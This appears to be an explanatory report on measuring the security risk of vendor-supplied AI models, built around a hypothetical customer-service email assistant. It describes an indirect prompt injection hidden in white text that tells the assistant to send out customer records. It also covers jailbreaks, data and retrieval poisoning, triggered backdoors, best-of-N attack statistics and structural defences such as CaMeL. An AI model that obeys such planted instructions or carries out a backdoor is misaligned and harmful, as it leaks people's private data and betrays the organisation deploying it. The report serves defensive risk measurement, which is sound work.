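# Measuring the Security Risk of AI Models Bought from Vendors

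## What security risk means when the model belongs to someone else

A third-party model is an AI model that an organisation uses but did not train and does not control. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company that trains or hosts the model is the vendor, and the organisation that pays for it and builds it into its own work is the buyer. The buyer usually has access to the model only through an API, an interface through which its software sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, say this arrangement exists because few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to train and run such models themselves.

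An organisation that buys an AI model from a vendor depends on something it cannot inspect. It wants to know how likely an attacker is to turn the model against it and how much damage that would do, but there is no agreed way to measure this. The difficulty is partly technical and partly that people use "security risk" to mean several different things.

### An assistant with access to the inbox

Suppose a company that sells and repairs boilers connects a vendor's model to its customer-service inbox. The model reads each email, looks up the sender in the customer records and writes a reply. It can also send the reply and change a record, for instance to correct an address. The company's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, tell the model to help customers with their own orders and disclose nothing about anyone else's.

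A stranger emails the company about a repair. Below the request, in white letters on a white background, the stranger has written instructions for the assistant to find the last hundred customers and send their names, addresses and phone numbers to an outside account. If the model does so, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that makes a model follow instructions planted by someone who has no right to give them. This one is indirect because the instructions were in content that the model read as part of its normal work. The attacker needed only the company's email address, not a password. The customers lose their privacy, and the company is held responsible.

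The attack works because a language model doesn't keep instructions separate from other text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text apart from the commands so that the database never runs it. A language model, however, receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and only predicts the next one. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them.

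An injection is direct when the attacker supplies the model's input personally. If the boiler company also put its assistant behind a chat window, a visitor could type instructions meant to override the company's own. A jailbreak looks similar, but it is user input that makes a model do what its vendor trained or configured it to refuse, as when a visitor coaxes the boiler assistant into writing malware. The victims are then the people who receive the malware. The customer records aren't exposed, but the company pays for the tokens. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that injections and jailbreaks overlap, because a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection.

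Data leakage is an outcome with many causes, including the stranger's email. It can happen without trickery too, when a customer asks an innocent question and the assistant fetches somebody else's file because nobody restricted the search. Models also memorise pieces of their training data, and vendors may keep logs of what customers send. Natanzi and Tang want any test of leakage to specify where the data was held, because fixing memorisation does not restrict what the assistant can search.

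Poisoning happens earlier, while the vendor is training its model. An attacker who gets text into the training data can shape what the model learns. Zhou and colleagues describe one practical way to do this, which is to buy expired web domains that published indexes of training data still point to. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in an email. The boiler company could run trials for months and see nothing wrong, because its trial emails would not contain the phrase. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues review, researchers planted backdoors that survived standard safety training. The attacker may never have heard of the boiler company, and every other buyer of the model is exposed too.

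Attackers can also plant text in the buyer's own documents. If the assistant searches old correspondence for answers, anyone who writes to the company adds to that archive. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which five planted texts per target question, in a collection of millions of documents, produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Other attackers may only want to run up the buyer's bill. In an attack called OverThink, the planted text contains decoy puzzles, which slowed a reasoning model by up to 46 times on one set of questions without changing its answers. Vendors charge by the token, so the buyer pays for the extra reasoning.

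### Likelihood and size

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to security in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI. There, risk depends on the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome if the threat comes about.

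NIST prescribes no formula. For the boiler company, though, the likelihood splits naturally into how often somebody tries and how often a try works, which gives a crude sum:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × average loss per success

If a company receives 200 hostile emails a year, one in a hundred succeeds and each success loses it £50,000, all invented figures, its expected loss is £100,000 a year. Testing the model measures only the success rate, and a finite number of tests estimates even that poorly. The number of emails and the loss per success can change the result just as much. The company's risk rises if it becomes a more popular target or doubles the number of customers on file, even if the model stays the same. An average also hides the year in which one email leads to the theft of the whole database, which is probably the year the company most wants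 to know about.

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to measure

Natanzi and Tang make this argument formally. They describe a deployment as a set of six components,

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

and hold that risk belongs to the whole set. In the boiler company's case the letters stand for the following:

- M, the model: the vendor's language model.
- C, the context: the standing instructions, and the software that joins them to each email and customer record.
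- D, the data: everything the assistant can look up.
- T, the tools: searching records, changing records, sending email.
- A, the authority: whether it acts with a junior clerk's permissions or an administrator's, and what it may do unasked.
- H, the human oversight: who checks its work, and who responds when something goes wrong.

The company's risk can differ enormously between systems that use the same model, M, even though the model is equally easy to fool in each. If a clerk has to approve each reply before it goes out, the stranger's email produces at worst a peculiar draft, provided that the clerk is paying attention. If the search covers only the sender's own file, the assistant can't reveal anyone else's address. David C similarly recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule came out of an online exchange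 between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Natanzi and Tang then rank deployments by exposure, how feasible an attack is, impact, the maturity of the defences and observability (whether the organisation could reconstruct an incident afterwards). They write the score as a function of these five factors but don't specify the function, so their method is a disciplined way to set priorities but not yet a measurement. They typically rate a public chatbot without tools as medium risk, although anyone can reach it. They rate an agent (a model that acts through tools) as high risk if it handles email, calendars or a browser, because untrusted messages can trigger actions under the user's authority. The worst cases, including the boiler assistant, combine untrusted content, private data and the power to act on the outside world.

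What to count also depends on whether the unit is the model or the system. Attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed in a given test, usually measures the model, while unauthorised access to data, or the time until somebody notices, measures the system. Natanzi and Tang warn against treating one kind of measure as the other, because a jailbreak that produces unpleasant text is less serious than an unauthorised email, and a model whose text looks harmless may have altered a database query.

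Buyers need some way to compare models, and if the other five components stay the same, a model that resists injection better will lower the risk. But a buyer cannot assume that a score from one system will hold in another. The size of the possible loss is easier to determine. David C takes the impact of an injection to be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and the boiler company can work that out from its own list of permissions without testing the model.

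NIST's own attention has moved the same way. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its attack catalogue on November 9, with comments open until December 18, and the new edition concentrates on agents. (Readers who go looking for it should know that NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write AI.)

### Who controls which layer

Zhou and colleagues divide a model service into five layers. Model supply covers the training data, the weights (the numbers that make up the model, learned in training) and any later customisation. The inference runtime is the software and hardware that run the model, often for many customers at once. The interface checks who is calling, enforces limits and measures usage for billing. Context assembly combines the instructions, the email and the customer record into a single input. Output covers the replies and the actions that follow.

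How much of this a buyer controls depends on how it obtains the model. With a public API, the buyer rents access to the vendor's machines. In a private deployment, the model runs in an environment that the buyer controls or audits, as is common in banks, hospitals and government. A reseller or gateway forwards requests to a model that it says comes from an upstream vendor. Zhou and colleagues also describe decentralised services, in which different parties run different pieces of one model. Their study mostly leaves out the safety of open weights, which a vendor publishes for anyone to download, but the same layers apply.

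| Layer | Public API | Private deployment | Reseller or gateway | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Vendor | Vendor | Upstream vendor, on the reseller's word | Vendor trained it; buyer holds a copy and can alter it |
| Inference runtime | Vendor | Buyer, or vendor under the buyer's audit | Reseller or upstream vendor | Buyer |
| Interface and metering | Vendor | Buyer or vendor, depending on the contract | Reseller, in front of any upstream vendor | Buyer |
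| Context assembly | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Output and actions | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |

With a public API, the boiler company controls the last two rows and takes the rest on trust, including caching. To save work, a runtime may keep its partial results for a piece of text and reuse them when another request begins the same way. The second request comes back faster, so a customer who times the responses can test guesses about what somebody else sent. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from the second half of 2024 that detected caching at eight of 17 commercial providers and found that seven of those eight shared the cache between customers. A buyer can do little about this from its side of the API. Customers could put 20 of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed in place on their own, but none of those 20 are cryptographic or hardware protections against the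 vendor itself.

A private deployment removes the risk from other customers sharing the system and can keep logs on the buyer's own systems. It doesn't reduce the risk from emails from strangers that the model reads, because these enter during context assembly, which the buyer already controlled. A reseller adds another company that can read every message and might substitute a cheaper model, and buyers have limited ways to check which model is answering. Zhou and colleagues call the property at risk here "service integrity", meaning that the model served and the usage billed match what the customer contracted for.

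Open weights remove some of these worries and add others. The buyer's copy does not change unless the buyer changes it, and nobody else sees the emails. But the model still carries the effects of whatever went into its training, and the buyer doesn't get any filters that the vendor runs on its own servers. The download may also be malicious. One scan of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts that ran code on the user's machine when loaded.

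Researchers have studied these layers unevenly. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concern whether the model follows the rules set for it, a topic that includes jailbreaks and injections. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together make up 13.3%. The real imbalance is probably greater, because the sample included only representative work on rule-following.

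### A secure model, a skilled hacker and a secure company

"AI security" can refer to a model's resistance to attack, its skill at attacking other software, or how well the vendor protects its offices and networks. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, reports that practitioners and standards-setters at an April meeting disagreed about even the basics, including what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure and how the answer should differ between third-party tools and the models underneath them. Gary McGraw, cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told the meeting that today's benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks rather than how secure the AI is.

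A model's high score for finding flaws in software is almost no help in predicting whether the boiler company's assistant will obey a stranger's email. The score does bear on the size of the loss if the assistant is hijacked, because an assistant with real hacking skill and access to a command line could do more damage than a clumsy one. The likelihood of that loss depends on how well the model resists hijacking. The vendor's corporate security is a separate matter. Attackers who break into the vendor's network might read the boiler company's emails in the logs without ever tricking the model, and a vendor with impeccable, certified network security can still sell a model that takes orders from strangers.

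### NIST's list of measurement problems

NIST lists third-party software, hardware and data first among seven obstacles to measuring AI risk. A system's developer and the organisation that deploys it may use different metrics or methods, and the developer may not be open about the ones it used. The way the customer integrates the product makes risk even harder to measure, especially when the customer lacks its own governance and technical safeguards.

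The boiler company has this problem. Its vendor might report the share of harmful requests, out of a fixed collection, that the model refuses. The company wants to know what share of hostile emails end with a customer's record leaving the company. Even if the vendor reports honestly, the company can't convert the vendor's figure into the one it needs, because the attacker, the system and the definition of success are all different.

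The other six obstacles make the gap wider:

- New risks emerge after deployment, and organisations need ways to track them.
- Experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable metrics, and people can game or oversimplify the ones that exist.
- Risk varies over a system's life. A latent problem may surface later, and a developer and a deployer see different risks in the same model.
- Laboratory results may differ from what happens in operation.
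- Some systems are opaque, whether by nature or because their makers documented them badly.
- Where AI replaces human work, a fair judgement needs a human baseline. The boiler company would have to know how often its clerks fell for the same sort of email.

NIST is revising the framework that contains this list, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A notice on the framework says that in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not affect the measurement problems. NIST has also begun to help organisations do their own measuring. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon, for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all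 test.

NIST also holds that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. It is therefore a mistake to treat the absence of bad results as a good result, or to assume that an unmeasured risk is severe. Suppose one vendor publishes an injection success rate of 2% and a rival publishes nothing. The boiler company may reasonably prefer the vendor that published its rate, and may require disclosure in its next contract, but it still does not know which model is safer to connect to its inbox.

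## Why a finite number of tests cannot give a security score

Suppose the boiler company tests its assistant with 200 hostile emails, and the assistant obeys none of them. The company now wants to estimate the chance that the next hostile email will work. Statistics can provide this kind of estimate for accidents, but for attacks it holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

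### Accidents and attacks

The company can use a random sample to estimate how often the assistant makes accidental mistakes, such as misreading an order number. If it checks the replies to 1,000 randomly chosen emails from last year and finds 12 such mistakes, the estimated error rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. This works because customers don't choose their words to confuse the assistant, so next year's emails will probably look much like last year's.

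Let f(x) be the probability that an input x makes the assistant do what an attacker wants. The accident rate corresponds to an average of f over the emails that ordinary people send. An attacker chooses which emails to send, so the attacker's success depends on the largest value of f over all the emails they could send, and a longer search brings them closer to it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible messages of 50 tokens. If one plausible message in ten million works reliably, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none that work, and the measured average will be zero. An attacker needs to find a working message only once, or can buy one from someone who already has.

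The average success rate of attacks can be far below what attackers eventually achieve, as a public competition in March and April 2025 showed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to attack agents that ran on 22 different models in 44 simulated workplaces, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. The average success rate was 12.7% per session, in which a participant could try several times. For every model, participants eventually achieved every kind of violation they were after, so the success rate by goal was 100%.

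Attackers also reuse prompts that work. One template from the competition had a slot for any harmful request. It succeeded on 58% of the target behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### What 200 clean tests establish

Let p be the chance that one hostile email works, and suppose that every test email has the same chance, independently of the others. The chance that none of n emails works is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve:

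(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n.

For the boiler company's 200 emails, the bound is 1.5%. If strangers send it 200 hostile emails a year, a 1.5% success rate would mean three successful attacks, costing £150,000 at the invented figure of £50,000 each. So even if no attack succeeds in the test, the company can't rule out a yearly loss larger than the £100,000 in the earlier example. To get the bound down to one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 tests with no successful attacks.

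Even this bound applies only to emails drawn at random from the same source as the test emails. If one employee wrote all 200, it covers only the kind of emails that employee would write. If the 200 emails were variations on five tricks, n is closer to five than to 200, and with n = 5 the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%.

It can be just as hard to tell what n is in a vendor's results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the report a vendor publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results) includes one perfect score. Shade, a tool from Gray Swan, makes adaptive attacks, revising them in response to how the target behaves. It made 200 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer. Every attempt failed when the model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before it acts.

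In the same results, the other success rates within 200 attempts are 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%. All are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that Shade attacked 14 scenarios 200 times each. If all 2,800 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.1%. But attempts at the same scenario share a task, a set of tools and an attacker that learns as it goes, so they aren't independent. Counting scenarios instead gives n = 14, and the data are then consistent with the same attacker breaking 19% of new scenarios within 200 attempts.

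The zero also depended on the test settings, since Shade broke the same model in 28.6% of scenarios with extended thinking off. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic added safeguards, the protections a vendor puts around a model. The safeguards probably did not cause the increase, since a difference of one scenario in 14 could easily be chance. Anthropic concluded from the perfect score that the test had become too easy and said it would develop stronger attacks.

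### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%. Measured results for Claude Opus 4.5 and competing models provide a check on this calculation.

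These values come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from the 2025 competition. The published version contains 4,700 attacks that had worked in the competition, up to five for each combination of model and scenario. The attacks are static, meaning that Gray Swan fixed them in advance and nobody changes them in response to the target. Gray Swan ran the test. Anthropic published the results as a bar chart when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and described the method in the system card. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists the values. The predictions below apply the formula to each model's one-attempt rate.

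| Model, with thinking on | 1 attempt | Within 10, measured | Within 10, predicted | Within 100, measured | Within 100, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
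| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates attack success for every model, and at 100 attempts its error is largest for Opus 4.5. It uses a single p for every scenario, but some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Attackers break the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later attempts face only the hard ones and succeed less often than the average rate would suggest. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this pattern in earlier jailbreak data. The measured results followed the formula for each individual prompt, but the average over 159 prompts rose more slowly than the formula predicts because a minority of the prompts were very resistant.

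A hypothetical split between vulnerable and resistant scenarios closely reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of scenarios, and that nothing works in the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% on one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, and we can't tell from the data whether the resistant ones are immune or would fail after a few thousand attempts. The collection has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 per scenario, so a scenario that resists 100 attempts might still have failed if there had been more attacks to try.

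A lower average than predicted is little reassurance to a buyer who doesn't know which kind of scenario its own system resembles. In the more vulnerable group of the hypothetical split, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts.

The figures don't estimate how often real attackers succeed, either, and they could be too high or too low. Willison's reading, that single injection attempts still work one time in 20, is true of this collection, but Gray Swan picked attacks that had already worked on several models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes them as "very strong". Most hostile emails are presumably weaker. But Anthropic warns in the system card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably do better than the benchmark suggests, and adaptive attackers have broken many published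 defences that did well against static attacks. The figures also depend on the mix of attacks. In the competition, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, yet when Gray Swan added direct attacks to the indirect ones in the later benchmark, success rates went up for every model.

Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The chance of at least one success still grows with the number of attempts, even when each attempt targets a different victim, so an attacker who doesn't care which company they compromise can send one email to a thousand inboxes.

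### Forecasts from small tests

If testing 100,000 attempts costs too much, a tester might measure the first few hundred and extend the curve. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this on the models of the time. Their attack submits the same harmful request again and again with random changes, such as odd capital letters, until the model complies. When they plotted the success rate (ASR) against the number of attempts N, it roughly followed a power law:

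−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. The researchers used the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts to 7,200 attempts had average errors of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, which are the ones a buyer would most want to be warned about.

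Schaeffer and colleagues later proved when to expect such a curve. A power law appears at large N only if the density of very resistant prompts, those with p near 0, behaves like p^(b−1), where p is the chance that one attempt on a prompt works. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the 2024 data, had no such group of resistant prompts. The attack broke every prompt within the available attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

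Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore model the spread of difficulty directly. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameter α describes how the probabilities behave near zero. With n attempts per request already measured, their preferred forecast for a larger number N is:

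ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

Researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge (the program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful). Their predictions had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's measured success rate straight into the formula for repeated attempts gave an average error of 12.04 points, mostly because a request that resists all 100 attempts gets an estimated success probability of exactly zero. The researchers' predictions were still too low for nine of the 12 combinations, by six points in the worst case.

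The results also cast doubt on ranking attacks by a single number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model beat random changes to the text on the first attempt, but random changes did better by 15 attempts. A ranking of models based on one attempt might also reverse with more attempts.

Feng and colleagues assume that attempts on a request are independent and have a constant probability of success, which is untrue of an attacker who learns. They also say that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and that the whole extrapolation may change if the requests change. *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) argues that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and that a speed-up other researchers had seen at large N may only reflect the limited size of the test sets. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest few prompts, a finite set stops behaving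 like the larger population it came from.

The success rate forecast for Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the choice of curve. Feng and colleagues' forecasting equation, with α set to match the results at 10 and 100 attempts, gives a success rate of about 79% at 1,000 attempts. A model that divides scenarios into vulnerable and immune ones gives 63%, however many more attempts are made.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over different queries instead of repeated attempts. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, they point out, while a deployed model may handle billions a day. Their method gets more information out of each query. A model that refuses a request in a test might still comply one time in 500, so they estimate that chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability p, and convert it into a score:

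ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues use a small test to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger set. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, fit a straight line, and extend that line to the larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives reason to expect the highest scores to fall on such a line.

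They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ones.

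In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. When they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku for useful instructions in any wording, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. A buyer without access to token probabilities would have to pay for roughly a million answers.

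The method also assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt, and say that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. The forecasts are therefore more useful to a vendor who wants to predict failures in ordinary traffic at scale than to the boiler company, which is worried about one determined attacker.

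### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Forecasts of this kind work only if the tester's results contain some evidence of the dangerous inputs, and someone who plants a backdoor can prevent that.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a service to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key that lets them slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer they want.

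The paper's first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a key. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes the classifier's answer if it finds one. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can see only the classifier's inputs and outputs (black-box access). Under those assumptions, no feasible number of tests will distinguish the clean classifier from the backdoored one.

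Someone with white-box access, meaning they can read the classifier's internal workings, might notice the extra component. The researchers' second construction addresses this case, but only for a simple kind of network that relies on randomly chosen features. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who has the complete network and the training data still can't detect the backdoor, provided that a certain problem about noisy equations is as hard as cryptographers think. The researchers give a similar construction for another simple network under a different assumption.

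Unless the cryptography is broken, these theorems rule out a general procedure that certifies any model as free of backdoors by querying it. They don't show that any vendor has planted an undetectable backdoor, or that real backdoors, which people make by cruder means, are undetectable. The white-box results also do not extend to large language models. The paper discusses ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, for example by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input.

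A model can contain a backdoor even if its vendor is honest. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

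About 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. One hundred documents did not work reliably. The attacker therefore did not need a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. For the largest model, 250 documents were roughly 0.00016% of the training text. Almost anybody could put 250 pages on the web, although getting them into a vendor's training data is harder.

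The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is less harmful than theft. It leaves open whether the same small number of poisoned documents could cause something worse, such as obeying a stranger, and whether the pattern holds for the much larger models that vendors sell. It suggests that a buyer shouldn't rely on the size of the training data for protection. The buyer also shouldn't expect its trial emails to contain the trigger, since a trigger of ten random lower-case letters would be one of about 141 trillion possible strings.

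### Stated attackers and structural limits

One objection is that engineers in other fields also rely on finite tests. They cannot test a bridge under every load, so they specify the load and make a claim about it. The equivalent in security is a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they want and how much effort they can put in. A bound from testing is meaningful relative to a threat model, and a buyer can sometimes enforce part of the threat model.

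Suppose the boiler company accepts its 1.5% upper bound and blocks any address after three suspicious emails. An attacker who uses attacks like those in the test has at most a 4.4% chance of success from one address. With 50 addresses, the same attacker has 150 attempts and up to a 90% chance. Although the test couldn't give the company a security score, it helped the company learn that it needs to limit attempts across addresses.

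In its 2026 system card, Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and risk being detected with each attempt. This is reasonable for a stranger who emails a boiler company, but less reasonable when the target is a popular product that an attacker can buy and practise on in private.

Another response is to stop relying on the model to resist attacks. Zhou and colleagues distinguish defences with an "empirical" guarantee, which rests on tests, from those with a structural guarantee, which follows from how the system is built. A language model doesn't separate instructions from other text, so a structural defence has to separate them outside the model.

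CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is one example. In the boiler company's case it would work roughly as follows:

1. A first model sees only the company's own request, such as "answer this customer's question about their next service". It writes a short program: read the email, extract the question, look up the sender's record, draft a reply, send it to the sender.
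2. A second model reads the email and extracts the question. It has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a misleading piece of text.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels against the company's rules before each action.

In the email, the stranger asks for the records of the last hundred customers. This may well fool the second model, but the program has already been written and has no step that exports customer records. The stranger might instead get the second model to return another customer's name, to make the program look up the wrong record. The software would then block that record from being sent, because its labels show that the stranger may not see it. Both protections work regardless of how often the second model is fooled. The design also gives some protection against backdoors,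 because a trigger hidden in an email never reaches the model that writes the program.

With its guarantee in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, while a system with no defence completed 84%. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and if the software asks for approval too often, the clerk will start clicking yes without checking. Some jobs don't fit the design. If the company wants the assistant to do whatever a customer reasonably requests by email, nobody can write the program before reading the email.

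The guarantee also covers only the system's actions, not the accuracy of its summaries. An attacker can still make the second model misreport an email, and a clerk who reads the summary may then do the damage by hand. The guarantee holds only if the software and the rules are correct, but a mistake in them is an ordinary bug that programmers can find by reading the code and fix permanently.

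## Standard benchmarks and what their scores measure

Benchmark scores are usually the first security figures a buyer sees, because they are available before the buyer has built anything to test. A benchmark is a standard test that people can run the same way on many models. A security benchmark has a set of attack prompts or agent tasks, a judge (a rule, a program or another model) that decides whether each attack succeeded, and a method for combining the results into a score. Its designers choose all three, and their choices can change a score as much as a real difference between models can.

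### Prompts and totals

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were intended to be harmful for a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the requests in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and found that some were not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category for political activities, jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had appeared to succeed over 80% of the time, but complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

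How the verdicts are combined can matter even more. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak worked on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, while a rival method called GCG worked on 31%. But they generated 392 answers per request with their own method and submitted the most harmful-looking one to the judge, while they generated only one answer per request with GCG. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

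Chouldechova and colleagues then tried Chu's 160 requests on Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. They asked for 50 answers to each request, with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the 2024 comparison had reached 88% on that model. The two judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

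A composite index can hide a weak score on one test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. If an index weighted five such tests equally, a model with 95 on the four ordinary tests and 50 on the adversarial one would average 86 and rank above a model with 85 on all five. A buyer worried about attackers should probably prefer the second model, but would need the separate scores to see why.

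### When the judge is wrong

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most large benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the benchmark will then report

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

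Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, where attacks succeed half the time on each and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

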